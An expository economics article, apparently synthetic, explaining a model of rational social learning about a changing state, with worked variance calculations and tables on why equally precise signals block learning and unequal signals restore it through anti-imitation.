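# Why Rational Agents with Equally Good Signals Can Fail to Learn from Each Other, and Why Better Signals Can Make Them Worse

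## Estimating a changing quantity from neighbors' guesses

In economics, social learning means forming beliefs partly by watching what others do, as when a farmer looks at what the neighbors have planted or a forecaster reads other forecasters. Much of the theory assumes that the truth stays fixed while people learn about it. *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2023) instead asks how well rational people can track a changing quantity. The answer depends heavily on how people's own information differs. When everyone's information is equally good, a person can remain badly informed even with an unlimited number of neighbors.

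A student about to look for her first job wants to know what people like her currently earn. She reads job advertisements and a salary survey. She also knows several people who graduated a year ago, and she can work out what they thought employers would pay from the salaries they held out for. Those graduates had done their own research and watched the graduates of the year before, just as a younger student will watch her next year. But pay has changed since last year's graduates looked for jobs, and however many of them she knows, they were all estimating last year's market.

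### The model

Time runs in periods, and in each period there is one true number that everybody wants to know, the state θ. In the example it is the going rate of pay, measured as a distance from its long-run average. The state changes by the rule

θₜ = ρθₜ₋₁ + νₜ

where ρ, the persistence, is a number no greater than 1, and νₜ is a fresh normal random change with mean 0 and variance 1. (The variance of 1 only fixes the units.) With ρ = 0.9, nine tenths of any departure from the average carries over to the next period, and in the long run the state has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. With ρ = 1 nothing pulls the state back, and it wanders without limit.

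People occupy fixed positions in a network. Each position has neighbors, which are other positions whose occupants it can observe, and observation need not be mutual. A position might be a room in a dormitory, or a junior post in a law firm whose holder works under certain seniors. Every period, a new agent takes over each position. She sees the estimates published in neighboring positions one period ago, then receives a private signal, which is the current state plus a normal error with variance σ². She publishes her own estimate of the current state and leaves. Signal variances may differ across positions, and the errors are independent of one another and of the changes in the state.

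An agent sees her neighbors' estimates from one period, but not the private signals behind them. The article also allows a longer memory. The model assumes she knows the network and the precision of everyone's signal, but Dasaratha and colleagues point out that she only needs to know how large her neighbors' errors usually are and how correlated those errors are. She could work this out from records of past estimates and actual states, much as a statistician fits a regression.

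Her payoff is minus the squared distance between her estimate and the current state, so her best estimate is the expected value of the state given everything she has seen. Since she acts once and then leaves, she has no reason to distort her estimate to influence later agents or to make it more useful to them. Each agent cares only about her own accuracy, so the group as a whole need not use its information well.

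The agents start with a flat prior, meaning they have no opinion at all about the state, so an agent without neighbors has only her private signal to go on. If the signal's variance is 2, her error variance is also 2. If she also used the long-run distribution of the state, with ρ = 0.9, her error variance would be about 1.45. The flat prior shortens the algebra without changing what agents learn from each other, because an ordinary prior would only mix a known constant into each estimate, and anyone who saw the estimate could remove the constant.

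### Weighing two readings

Everything an agent does comes down to combining readings of different quality. Suppose she has two unbiased readings of the same number, with independent errors of variance a and b. If she puts weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, the error of the mixture has variance w²a + (1 − w)²b. That expression is smallest when

w = (1/a) / (1/a + 1/b)

The precision of a reading is the reciprocal of its variance, so the rule is to weight each reading in proportion to its precision. Substituting this w back in gives an error variance of 1/(1/a + 1/b). The precision of the mixture is the sum of the two precisions, so a second reading, however poor, never makes the estimate worse for a person who weights it correctly.

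Suppose the private signal has variance σ² = 2 and the agent knows last period's state exactly. Her best forecast from that alone is ρ times last period's state. The error in this forecast is the new random change, which has variance 1. The forecast therefore has precision 1 and the signal has precision 1/2, so she puts weight 2/3 on the forecast and 1/3 on the signal. Her estimate has an error variance of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Equal weights would give an error variance of 3/4, and the private signal alone would give 2.

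Real agents do not know last period's state. They infer it from their neighbors. Dasaratha and colleagues define an agent's social signal as her best guess of last period's state from her neighbors' estimates alone. The variance of the error in that guess is the aggregation error, κ², which is zero if the neighbors' estimates reveal last period's state exactly. To use the social signal today, the agent multiplies it by ρ. The resulting forecast is wrong for two independent reasons, since she misjudged last period's state and since the state has moved again, so its variance, the forecast error K, is

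K = ρ²κ² + 1

She then combines the forecast with her private signal by precision, and the variance of the error in her published estimate, the estimate error V, is

V = 1 / (1/σ² + 1/K)

with weight K/(K + σ²) on her private signal and the rest on the forecast. A paper on estimates that travel by word of mouth, *Do Hierarchical Networks Actually Learn?* (2026), likens arithmetic of this kind to an electrical circuit. Passing information along adds variances, as resistances add in series. Combining separate pieces of information adds precisions, as conductances add in parallel. Here the step from last period to this one is the series part, and the meeting of forecast and private signal is the parallel part.

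Since σ² is given, V depends on the rest of society only through κ². A lower κ² always means a lower V. It also leaves the agent at least as well off in any other decision that depends on the current state, because it gives her a more precise normal reading. So one number, her aggregation error, measures how well social learning works for her.

### The most that neighbors can reveal

K cannot fall below 1, however many neighbors an agent has. Her neighbors formed their estimates last period, from signals about the state in that period and earlier ones. The state has changed since then, and the change is independent of everything before it, so their estimates contain no information about it. At best, the estimates let her work out last period's state exactly. An agent with σ² = 2 therefore always has V between 2/3 and 2.

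How fast could she approach the lower figure as her circle grows? The simplest case is one in which her neighbors have no neighbors of their own, so that each just publishes a private signal. Their errors are then independent, and the average of d of them has variance σ²/d. With σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9 the formulas above give these values:

| Neighbors | Aggregation error κ² | Forecast error K | Estimate error V | Weight on own signal |
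|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.62 | 1.134 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.162 | 0.735 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.016 | 0.674 | 0.34 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.33 |

A single isolated neighbor takes her from 2 to 1.134, and ten bring her most of the remaining way.

Cleverer behavior could improve on this only slightly. Dasaratha and colleagues show that on any network, whatever rules people follow, an agent with d neighbors has an aggregation error of at least c/d, where the constant c depends on the persistence ρ and the range of signal variances but not on the network. They state the result for ρ strictly between −1 and 1. They prove it by showing that the limit holds even for an agent who sees all her neighbors' private signals from last period and everyone's private signals from two or more periods ago. Her neighbors' estimates can't give her more information than that, because news from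 people outside her neighborhood takes at least one extra period to reach her.

Even infinitely many old signals can at best reveal the exact state of two periods ago. The state then changed by an amount with variance 1 before last period, so all the old signals together are worth at most one signal about last period's state with precision 1. She also has d signals from last period, each with precision 1/σ². With σ² = 2, the old signals are worth at most two extra neighbors' signals, so her aggregation error cannot be less than 2/(d + 2). This lower bound is 0.167 for ten neighbors and 0.0196 for a hundred. When neighbors publish only their own signals, the error is already close to the bound, at 0.2 and 0.02 in the table.

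Here, good aggregation means that the aggregation error shrinks toward zero as neighborhoods grow. The fastest possible rate is 1/d. A large neighborhood contains enough information for good aggregation, but agents in a connected society observe their neighbors' estimates, not the neighbors' raw signals. Each neighbor has already combined her signal with what she inferred from her own neighbors, because doing so improves her estimate.

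### Equilibrium as a fixed point

To weight her neighbors' estimates properly, an agent must know how accurate they are. That accuracy depends on how the neighbors weighted their own neighbors' estimates, and so on back through earlier periods. This circular dependence is easiest to follow with two positions, each of which observes only the other. Suppose two university departments each produce one graduate a year, and each student knows only last year's graduate from the other department. Let σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9 again, and start with a first cohort that has nobody to observe.

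The members of the first cohort publish their private signals, with V = 2. Each member of the second cohort sees one estimate of variance 2, so κ² = 2 and V falls to 1.134. The third cohort sees estimates of variance 1.134 and reaches 0.979. The next two reach 0.945 and 0.938. V settles at about 0.936, the only value at which people who respond optimally to the previous cohort's estimates produce estimates with the same error variance. By then everyone puts a weight of about 0.47 on her own signal, and the weight stays constant. In this equilibrium, each position uses a fixed rule that is linear in what its occupant sees, and each rule is the best reply to all the others.

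An agent with more than one neighbor needs to know the covariances of her neighbors' errors as well as the variances. Suppose each neighbor's estimate has an error variance of 1 and any two neighbors' errors have a covariance of 0.5, perhaps because they all watched the same people the year before. Averaging two estimates gives an error variance of 0.75, compared with 0.5 if the errors were independent. Averaging ten gives 0.55, and averaging a hundred gives 0.505. The variance never falls below 0.5, however many estimates she averages, because averaging reduces only the part of each error that the neighbors don't share.

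The general rule for the weights covers both features. The agent observes her private signal and each neighbor's estimate, which she multiplies by ρ to forecast the current state. For two neighbors j and k, the covariance of their forecast errors is ρ² times the covariance of their original errors, plus 1, because both forecasts miss the same latest change in the state. The private signal's error has variance σ² and is uncorrelated with the forecast errors. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, in *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State Online Appendix*, find the weights by minimizing the variance of the combined error, subject to the weights summing to 1. At the minimum, every observation's error has the same covariance with the error of the final estimate. If one observation's covariance were lower, the agent could reduce the variance by moving a little weight toward it. This condition allows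 negative weights, and sometimes the agent does best by subtracting a neighbor's estimate.

The weights depend only on variances and covariances, not on the guesses themselves. An outsider who knew the network could therefore use the covariances of one cohort's errors to compute the next cohort's weights, and use those weights to compute the next cohort's covariances. An equilibrium is a table of covariances that this computation returns unchanged. Each agent in effect runs a Kalman filter, the standard procedure for tracking a moving object from noisy readings. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018) draw this comparison in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, an earlier version of the article, and add that other agents' behavior determines the data each filter receives.

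Dasaratha and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists. With two departments, this year's error variance must lie between 2/3 and 2 whatever last year's was, because a rational agent does no worse than her private signal and no better than someone who knows last period's state. The rule that turns last year's variance into this year's is continuous and maps the interval from 2/3 to 2 into itself, so its graph must cross the line where the two variances are equal. For whole tables of covariances, the same reasoning needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous map of a closed, bounded and convex set into itself leaves some point unchanged. The bounds on the variances also bound the covariances, which gives such a set.

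The proof needs one more step because time in the main model has no beginning. A rule that looks sensible for each agent may not determine what the population does. For example, if everyone repeated last period's estimate, any constant number, repeated forever, would be consistent with the rule. The equilibrium rules avoid this problem because the influence of old signals fades and the weights alone determine all the estimates.

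Restricting attention to linear rules loses little generality. When others use linear rules, everything an agent sees is jointly normal with the state, so her best reply is linear even if she can choose any rule. If time does have a first period, linearity need not be assumed. The first generation uses only its private signals, in a linear way, so every later generation's best reply is also linear.

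Dasaratha and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique in networks with symmetric neighbors, where any two agents observed by the same person themselves observe the same set of people. Nobody has proved this for general networks. The obvious approach would be to show that each round of updating brings any two tables of covariances closer together, but Dasaratha and colleagues' numerical checks show that this is false in general for several natural measures of distance. Yet in all their computed examples, repeated updating ended at the same covariances from every starting point. The version with a first period has a unique equilibrium on every network, but its covariances change over time, and there is no general proof that they converge.

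### The DeGroot rule

In equilibrium, each agent estimates the quantity by taking a weighted sum of her neighbors' last estimates and her own signal, with the same weights every period. This rule closely resembles a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974. In his model, each person starts with an opinion and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of her own and her neighbors' current opinions. The weights are given at the outset and never change.

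Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, gives an example with three people. The first weights all three opinions equally, the second gives half to her own and half to the first person's, and the third gives three quarters to her own and one quarter to the second person's. If the opinions start at 1, 0 and 0, they move to 1/3, 1/2 and 0 after one round and to 5/18, 5/12 and 1/8 after two. All three eventually converge to 3/11, because the weights give the first person's starting opinion 3/11 of the total influence and the other two 4/11 each. A group that averages opinions this way always reaches consensus if every person is connected to every other through a chain of observation and the weights do not make opinions cycle. If the starting opinions are independent, unbiased estimates of a fixed truth, the consensus of a growing group converges to the truth exactly when every person's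 influence shrinks to zero.

As Wolitzky says, a rational learner usually wouldn't keep averaging in this way. After the first round, others' opinions contain information she has already heard, but she goes on averaging as though it were new. In the changing-state model, rational calculation does lead agents to use constant weights, because their situation is the same every period. The state changes once, and a new round of private signals replaces the information that has gone stale. The group never reaches a consensus because agents keep receiving different signals about a state that keeps changing.

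The origin of the weights matters most when the environment changes. If one person in DeGroot's model gets a better starting opinion, everyone still weights her opinion as before. In the equilibrium model, an agent whose signal improves puts more weight on it, so her published estimate becomes a different mixture of new and old information. The people who observe her then adjust their own weights, which changes the errors in their estimates. These adjustments spread through the network until the covariances reach a new fixed point.

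## How equal signals hide the latest change

The problem appears even in a network with no feedback between people. Dasaratha and colleagues describe a source, many media outlets and a member of the public. The source knows the state exactly and announces it every period. Each outlet sees the announcement one period late and also has a private signal about the current state. The member of the public has no signal and sees only the outlets' estimates from the previous period. The state is a random walk (ρ = 1), so the best forecast from an old announcement is the announcement itself.

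Each outlet is therefore in the same position as an agent who knows last period's state exactly. With σ² = 2, it again gives a weight of one third to its private signal and two thirds to old information, which here is the announcement.

When the member of the public averages many of these estimates, the errors in the private signals cancel. What remains is one third of last period's state plus two thirds of the state one period earlier, which equals the earlier state plus one third of the latest change. Suppose the average is 10.5. The state may have been 10 two periods ago and then risen by 1.5 to 11.5 last period. It may have stayed at 10.5 in both periods. Or it may have been 11 and fallen by 1.5 to 9.5. All three histories produce the same average, so adding a thousand more outlets would not help distinguish them.

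She can't escape by weighting the outlets more cleverly. Her weights must sum to 1, since otherwise her estimate would be systematically off whenever the state was far from zero. But every outlet's estimate mixes the two states in the proportions one third and two thirds, so any weights that sum to 1 give the same mixture, even if she puts large positive weights on some outlets and negative weights on others. All that her choice affects is how much of the outlets' private noise survives, and equal weights leave the least. With n outlets her aggregation error is

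κ² = (2/3)² + 2/(9n)

where the first term comes from the part of the latest change that the average misses, and the second from the outlets' private errors. One outlet gives 0.667, ten give 0.467 and a thousand give 0.445. The limit is 4/9, or about 0.444.

Older information is a confound when all the neighbors' estimates contain it and averaging cannot remove it. Here that information was correct when the source announced it. In the earlier version of the article, Dasaratha and colleagues used a state that never changed and a source with a single noisy signal, so the confound was the source's error. In the published version the source makes no errors, and the difficulty arises only because the state changes. If the state were fixed, the public would learn the truth from any one outlet.

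Each outlet is doing the best it can for itself. If outlets published their private signals alone, the public could average them and recover last period's state, but each outlet's error variance would rise from 2/3 to 2. The example also depends on all outlets mixing in the same proportions. If some had better signals than others, their proportions would differ and the public could separate the two states, as the next section explains.

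### Where the result holds

In the media example information flows one way, from an exact source to a public that nobody observes. In a society where people learn from one another there is no such source, and old information can circulate for a long time. Proposition 2 of the article covers this case. It concerns a sequence of networks that satisfy four conditions:

- Each network is strongly connected, which means that a chain of observation leads from every position to every other.
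- Each network has symmetric neighbors: people with a common observer all watch the same people.
- Every private signal has the same variance σ².
- Memory is one period (m = 1), so agents see only their neighbors' last estimates.

Under these conditions, each network has exactly one equilibrium. Every agent's aggregation error in these equilibria is above some positive number ε, which is the same for the whole sequence of networks. So even if neighborhoods grow without limit, no agent comes close to knowing last period's state.

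If all observation is mutual, only two kinds of network qualify. One is the complete network, provided each agent also sees the last estimate made at her own position. Otherwise, two of her neighbors would observe slightly different sets, since each would see the other but not herself. The other is the complete bipartite network, in which people form two groups and each person observes everyone in the other group and nobody in her own. The smallest example is the two university departments with one graduate each.

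Dasaratha and colleagues note that one-way observation allows a larger variety of networks with symmetric neighbors. To see which ones, put all positions that observe exactly the same people into one group. Symmetric neighbors implies that everyone an agent observes belongs to the same group, so each group observes only one group, possibly itself. Since a chain of observation must lead from everyone to everyone, the groups must form a single ring. Each group must also observe every member of the next one, because no chain would reach a member whom nobody observed. A ring of one group is the complete network, and a ring of two is the bipartite one. In a ring of three, London analysts might all read the Tokyo office, Tokyo analysts the New York office, and New York analysts the London office. The proposition therefore applies to a narrow family of very regular networks.

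The result fails without strong connection. The isolated neighbors of the previous section meet the other three conditions, because they all observe the same empty set of people. Yet the aggregation error of the agent who observes them shrinks to zero as their number grows. The proposition holds only when the neighbors have themselves learned from others.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

Take a group of n people whom some other group observes. They all look at the same estimates, so they share one social signal, with aggregation error κ² and forecast error K = ρ²κ² + 1. Their private signals are equally precise, so they all put the same weight w = K/(K + σ²) on their own signals. Their estimates then differ only by the noise in those signals, and an observer has no reason to treat one of them differently from another. Her best guess of last period's state is the plain average of their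 estimates. The error in that average has one part from the group's shared forecast and one from private noise, so the observer's aggregation error is

new κ² = (1 − w)²K + w²σ²/n = (σ⁴K + σ²K²/n) / (K + σ²)²

Everything that passes from one generation to the next is therefore in a single number for each group. To see whether repeated updating can lead to more than one resting point, ask how strongly the new κ² responds to the old one. Writing x for K/σ², the slope is

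ρ²(1 − (1 − 2/n)x) / (1 + x)³

This slope is at most 1/(1 + x)² and at least −1/27. Since K is at least 1, x is at least 1/σ², so the slope stays below 1 by a fixed margin. If two societies start with different aggregation errors, each round of updating shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a fixed proportion. The updating map is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updating converges to that point from any start.

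Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz (2011), in *Social Learning in a Changing World*, had proved the same result for complete networks when the state follows a random walk. Their proof also covers unequal signals and gives the same lower limit of −1/27 on the slope. They also showed that the distance from the steady state shrinks exponentially.

In the online appendix, Dasaratha and colleagues use the envelope theorem to give a shorter argument for uniqueness in all networks with symmetric neighbors. By this theorem, when a person has chosen her weights optimally, a small change in her circumstances affects her error as if her weights stayed fixed. This justifies holding the observer's weights fixed, but the appendix also holds fixed the weights that her neighbors put on their own social signals. The theorem doesn't cover those weights, because the neighbors choose them to minimize their own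 errors, not hers. As a result, the appendix overstates the slope. In a very large network with σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, its formula gives 0.28 at the equilibrium, while the exact slope is 0.05. Uniqueness still holds, since the direct calculation above covers equal signals. For unequal signals, the calculation by Frongillo and colleagues works for any persistence once the slope is multiplied by ρ².

### Why old states keep their weight

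Growing neighborhoods can remove the noise term w²σ²/n but not the rest of the expression for the new κ². So every agent's aggregation error is at least

σ⁴K / (K + σ²)²

where K is the forecast error of the people she observes. K is at least 1. It is at most 1 + σ², because a social signal is never worse than a single neighbor's estimate and that estimate is never worse than the neighbor's private signal. Over this whole range the expression stays away from zero. With σ² = 2 it lies between 4/9 and 1/2, so no agent in any of these networks has an aggregation error below 0.444. This proves the second half of the proposition.

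The lower limit exists because people rely more on the past when they have good information about it. If the neighbors know the previous state almost exactly, they give it a large weight, two thirds when σ² = 2, and their estimates contain mostly old information. If they know it badly, they rely on it less, but what they include is less accurate. Dasaratha and colleagues use the first case in their own proof. They suppose that everyone achieves a tiny aggregation error, then show that everyone must put so much weight on information from two or more periods ago that the error cannot be tiny.

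This happens over time in an infinitely large society that starts with no history. Let σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9 in a complete network. The first cohort has nobody to observe, so it publishes its private signals. The second cohort averages those signals and learns last period's state exactly, which gives it the lowest possible error variance, 0.667. Only this cohort achieves excellent learning, because only its predecessors had nobody to learn from. The third cohort is in the position of the member of the public in the media example, with an aggregation error of 0.444 and an error variance of 0.810. These rise to 0.482 and 0.820 for the fourth cohort and stay near 0.484 and 0.821 for later cohorts.

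### The large-network equation

As the observed group grows without limit, the noise term vanishes and κ² = σ⁴K/(K + σ²)². Substituting this into K = 1 + ρ²κ² gives one equation in one unknown:

K = 1 + ρ²Kσ⁴ / (K + σ²)²

Dasaratha and colleagues write this equation as a pair, one for the variance of an agent's error and one for the covariance between two agents' errors. In a large network, that covariance equals κ², because averaging removes all of the neighbors' errors except the part they share. The equation describes any large network with symmetric neighbors, as long as all the neighborhoods grow, because each group in the ring faces the same calculation.

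For σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the solution is K ≈ 1.392, so κ² ≈ 0.484 and V ≈ 0.821, while the best possible V is 0.667. The table compares the complete network with the isolated neighbors. In the complete network, the number of neighbors includes the agent's own position.

| Neighbors | κ², isolated neighbors | κ², complete network | V, isolated neighbors | V, complete network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
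| 1 | 2 | 0.936 | 1.134 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.831 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.487 | 0.674 | 0.822 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.484 | 0.667 | 0.821 |

With up to three neighbors, an agent is better off if those neighbors have learned from others, because each of their estimates is more accurate. With four or more, she would learn more from neighbors who had never learned from anyone. The difference grows with the number of neighbors. Going from ten neighbors to infinitely many reduces her error variance by 0.068 if they have never learned from others and by 0.010 if they have.

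The equilibrium rule behind these numbers is

estimate = w × private signal + (1 − w) × ρ × average of last period's estimates

The article's formula for this rule in the complete network omits the factor ρ, so it is correct only if ρ = 1. The general formula for the weights and the equations for large networks include ρ, so the omission doesn't affect the results.

Applying the rule repeatedly shows how much of each past change the estimates miss. In the large network with σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, w is about 0.41. Only the private signals contain any news of the latest change in last period's state, so the average estimate of that state misses 59 percent of the change. Two rounds of private signals have carried news of the change one period earlier, and the average misses 35 percent of what remains of it. For the two changes before that, the missing shares are 20 and 12 percent. Information about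 every change eventually reaches the estimates, but by then the state has moved several more times. The latest change alone accounts for about 72 percent of the aggregation error, because recent changes are both the most poorly known and the least faded.

### How large the loss can be

Between 0.821 and 0.667 there is only a modest gap. Corollary 2 of the article shows that in other cases the gap has no upper limit. It takes a complete network with equal signal variances and one period of memory, and supposes that everyone follows the rule above with the same weight w, whether or not w is optimal. The missed parts of successive past changes then have variances (1 − w)², (1 − w)⁴ρ², (1 − w)⁶ρ⁴ and so on. The changes are independent, so these variances add up, and the sum of the series is a lower limit on the error variance of anyone's estimate:

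V ≥ (1 − w)² / (1 − ρ²(1 − w)²)

An agent's own signal noise adds w²σ² to this. Suppose the private signals become very noisy and the persistence approaches 1. If agents put almost no weight on their signals, the denominator goes to zero and the error becomes unbounded. If they keep w well above zero, w²σ² becomes unbounded instead. So V grows without limit in equilibrium, whatever the size of the network. An agent who knew last period's state would never have an error variance above 1, however noisy her signal.

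The loss becomes large only if the signals are noisy and the state is persistent. V can never exceed σ², so precise signals limit the damage by themselves. Low persistence also limits it, because old mistakes fade along with the old state. In a large network K equals 1/(1 − ρ²(1 − w)²), which is always less than the state's long-run variance of 1/(1 − ρ²). The large-network equation gives these error variances:

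| Signal variance σ² | V at ρ = 0.9 | V at ρ = 1 | V if last period's state were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.546 | 0.555 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 6.94 | 0.990 |

In the bottom row, someone relying only on her private signal would have an error variance of 100. Using her neighbors' estimates cuts that to 3.83 or 6.94, which is still four to seven times the error variance she could reach if those estimates revealed what her neighbors jointly knew about last period.

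### What an infinite crowd is worth

When the state is a random walk, the large-network equation has a simpler form. With ρ = 1 it says that (K − 1)(K + σ²)² = σ⁴K. Multiplying out the left side produces a term σ⁴K that cancels with the right, and what is left is

σ⁴ = K(K − 1)(K + 2σ²)

For σ² = 1, the solution is K ≈ 1.247 and V ≈ 0.555, the value that Frongillo and colleagues found for this case. They also found that V is 2 − √2, or about 0.586, when two people observe both of their last estimates. Replacing one companion with infinitely many therefore reduces the error variance by only about 0.03, while knowing last period's state would reduce it to 0.5.

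A useful way to measure the crowd is to compare it with one person who has no neighbors but remembers all her own past signals. Dasaratha and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their equations. The best such a person can do is to run a Kalman filter on her signals. If her information each period amounts to one reading with error variance r, her forecast error follows a standard recursion, which TU Berlin's *Steady-State Kalman Filter and the DARE* sets out. For a random walk whose changes have variance 1, the recursion is

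next K = 1 + Kr / (K + r)

It settles where K(K − 1) = r. If she gets N independent signals of variance σ² each period, their average has variance σ²/N, so her forecast error satisfies K(K − 1) = σ²/N. The crowd's equation can take the same form, since dividing it by K + 2σ² gives K(K − 1) = σ⁴/(K + 2σ²). Matching the two shows that the crowd forecasts exactly as well as one person with

N = 2 + K/σ²

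signals a period. With σ² = 2 that is about 2.7 signals. As the signals become noisier, K grows much more slowly than σ², and the number falls toward 2. At σ² = 100, a member of the infinite crowd has a forecast error of about 7.46. One person with perfect memory has 7.59 if she gets two signals a period and 10.5 if she gets one. In every period infinitely many new signals arrive, and all but about two of them might as well not exist.

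The crowd is worth more signals a period when each signal is precise, about 12 at σ² = 0.1. But at that precision a single signal is already good enough that the other people add little in absolute terms.

Splitting the forecast error at σ² = 100 into two parts shows where the value goes. A person who gets one signal a period puts a weight of 0.095 on each new reading. Of her forecast error of 10.5, about 5.5 comes from lag, because her estimate responds slowly to changes in the state, and about 5.0 comes from the noise in her signals. In the infinite crowd, averaging removes the noise part completely. But each member of the crowd has a better forecast than the lone observer, so she rationally puts less weight on her own new signal, 0.069 instead of 0.095. News of a change can enter the crowd's estimates only through new signals, so those estimates respond more slowly, and the lag part rises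 from 5.5 to 7.5.

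## How unequal signals restore learning, and unequal positions do not

An observer can separate new information from old by subtraction if people's estimates mix the two in different proportions. With equally good signals, every estimate mixes them in the same proportions, so no choice of weights can separate them.

Suppose that half of the outlets in the media example keep a signal variance of 2, while the other half spend more on reporting and bring theirs down to 1/2. The imprecise outlets still put one third of their weight on their own signals and two thirds on the source's old announcement. The precise outlets do the reverse. With many outlets in each group the private errors cancel, and a member of the public can compute two averages:

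precise average = 2/3 × last period's state + 1/3 × the state before it

imprecise average = 1/3 × last period's state + 2/3 × the state before it

Last period's state is exactly twice the precise average minus the imprecise average. An imprecise average of 10.5 still fits all three of the earlier histories, but the precise average would be 11 after the rise, 10.5 after no change and 10 after the fall.

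Anti-imitation means putting negative weight on someone's estimate to subtract what it shares with others. The imprecise outlets get negative weight because their poor signals make them rely more on old information, so their estimates contain more of the confound. Subtracting those estimates removes the confound from the precise outlets' average. The negative weight does not mean that the imprecise outlets are wrong or biased. If the public saw only those outlets, it would give each of them a positive weight.

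### Subtraction when everyone watches everyone

In a complete network there is no source that announces the truth. Everyone sees the same estimates, so everyone has the same social signal and makes the same forecast from it, and that forecast may be wrong. Let group A have the more precise signals and group B the less precise ones. Write α for the weight that members of A put on the common forecast and β for the weight that members of B put on it. By the precision rule,

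α = σ_A² / (K + σ_A²) and β = σ_B² / (K + σ_B²)

where K is the forecast error, so α is smaller than β. In a very large network, the next cohort sees

average of A = (1 − α) × state + α × common forecast

average of B = (1 − β) × state + β × common forecast

These are two equations in two unknowns, and the solution for the state is

state = (β × average of A − α × average of B) / (β − α)

The common forecast cancels completely, whatever errors it contains and however old they are. People who know the past well still rely heavily on that forecast, but their successors can now remove it. Everyone in a very large network then learns last period's state almost exactly, so K is close to 1. With signal variances of 2 and 3, α is 2/3 and β is 3/4, and the estimate of last period's state is nine times A's average minus eight times B's.

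If nobody puts more than some weight w on her own signal, every estimate misses at least a share 1 − w of the latest change in the state. Any average of those estimates with positive weights misses at least that share too, so the aggregation error is at least (1 − w)² in a crowd of any size. Dasaratha and colleagues prove a result of this kind for any network, so good aggregation requires anti-imitation unless some people publish estimates based almost entirely on their own signals. A later section considers whether real people anti-imitate.

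### What the subtraction costs

Multiplying one average by nine and another by minus eight also multiplies the private noise left in each. In a finite network, an agent has to balance the noise against the confound. Suppose the groups have n_A and n_B members. The noise variances left in their averages are

a = (1 − α)²σ_A² / n_A and b = (1 − β)²σ_B² / n_B

If she puts a total weight x on A's average and 1 − x on B's, her aggregation error is

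K(xα + (1 − x)β)² + x²a + (1 − x)²b

The first term is the error of the common forecast, as far as it survives in her mixture, and the other two are noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = (b + Kβ(β − α)) / (a + b + K(α − β)²)

and substituting this back gives the smallest error she can reach:

κ² = (ab + K(aβ² + bα²)) / (a + b + K(α − β)²)

The other quantities depend on K = ρ²κ² + 1, so the equilibrium is the value of κ² that satisfies both equations. This value is unique by the argument of Frongillo and colleagues. In their online appendix, Dasaratha and colleagues give a related expression for two equal-sized groups, but they define K as a variance and then use it as a precision. The formula above comes directly from the rule for individual estimates.

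The denominator becomes easier to interpret if one subtracts A's average from B's. The state cancels, and what is left is β − α times the error of the common forecast, plus noise. The disagreement between the two groups is therefore a noisy reading of how wrong the common forecast was. The forecast's error contributes K(α − β)² to the variance of this disagreement, and private noise contributes a + b. Let D be the ratio of the first quantity to the second. When α and β are close, the formula is approximately

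κ² ≈ Kα² / (1 + D)

With equal signals, D is zero because the two groups disagree only by chance, and the error stays near Kα², as in the previous section. Any difference in the weights makes D positive. Since a and b shrink like 1/n as the population n grows, D then grows in proportion to n, and the error goes to zero.

With σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the aggregation error in the limit is 0.484 if the two signal variances are exactly equal and zero if they differ at all. In a finite network, the error changes gradually as the variances move apart. The next table gives the equilibrium aggregation error when half the people have a signal variance of 2 and the other half have the variance at the top of the column.

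| People | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.486 | 0.481 | 0.330 | 0.193 | 0.100 |
| 600 | 0.485 | 0.454 | 0.188 | 0.084 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.484 | 0.199 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| no limit | 0.484 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 2 and 2.1 removes almost none of the error with 200 people, but more than half of it with 10,000. In the approximation, the error falls by half when D reaches 1, which happens when the weights α and β differ by √((a + b)/K). Because a + b is proportional to 1/n, the difference in weights needed to halve the error is proportional to 1/√n. If K stays at its equal-signal value, that difference is about 0.98/√n, which is 0.07 for 200 people, 0.04 for 600 and 0.01 for 10,000.

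In the earlier version of the article, Dasaratha and colleagues computed equilibria by repeated updating. They reported that, with signal variances of 2 and 3, going from 200 people to 600 raises the precision of group A's estimates by 5.2 percent, which matches the increase calculated from the errors in the table.

Agents begin to anti-imitate when the difference in variance is still too small for it to help much. With two groups of equal size, the weight on group B turns negative as soon as σ_B² − σ_A² exceeds 2(K + σ_B²)/n. In a network of 600 people where group A has a variance of 2, this happens when group B's variance passes about 2.011. At 2.1, agents already subtract B's estimates, but their aggregation error has fallen only from 0.485 to 0.454. Even when the difference is large, they do not remove the whole confound. With 600 people and variances of 2 and 3, complete removal would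 take total weights of 8.6 on A and −7.6 on B. The best weights are 7.3 and −6.3, because removing the rest of the confound would add more error from noise than it would eliminate.

Even when unequal signals restore learning, it is still much less efficient than seeing everyone's signals directly. In a very large network with signal variances of 2 and 3, the aggregation error is about 60/n. It would be 2.4/n if the same people published their private signals. A crowd that mixes old and new information therefore has to be 25 times as large to be equally accurate. With variances of 2 and 2.1, the error is eventually about 3,400/n. It still shrinks at the fastest possible rate, but the population must reach hundreds of thousands before the error falls to 0.01.

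### When neighbors watch different people

On a complete network, the subtraction removes the confound exactly because both groups use the same forecast. In most networks, two people observe different neighbors and so make different forecasts. Subtracting one group's average from another's could then leave the difference between their confounds.

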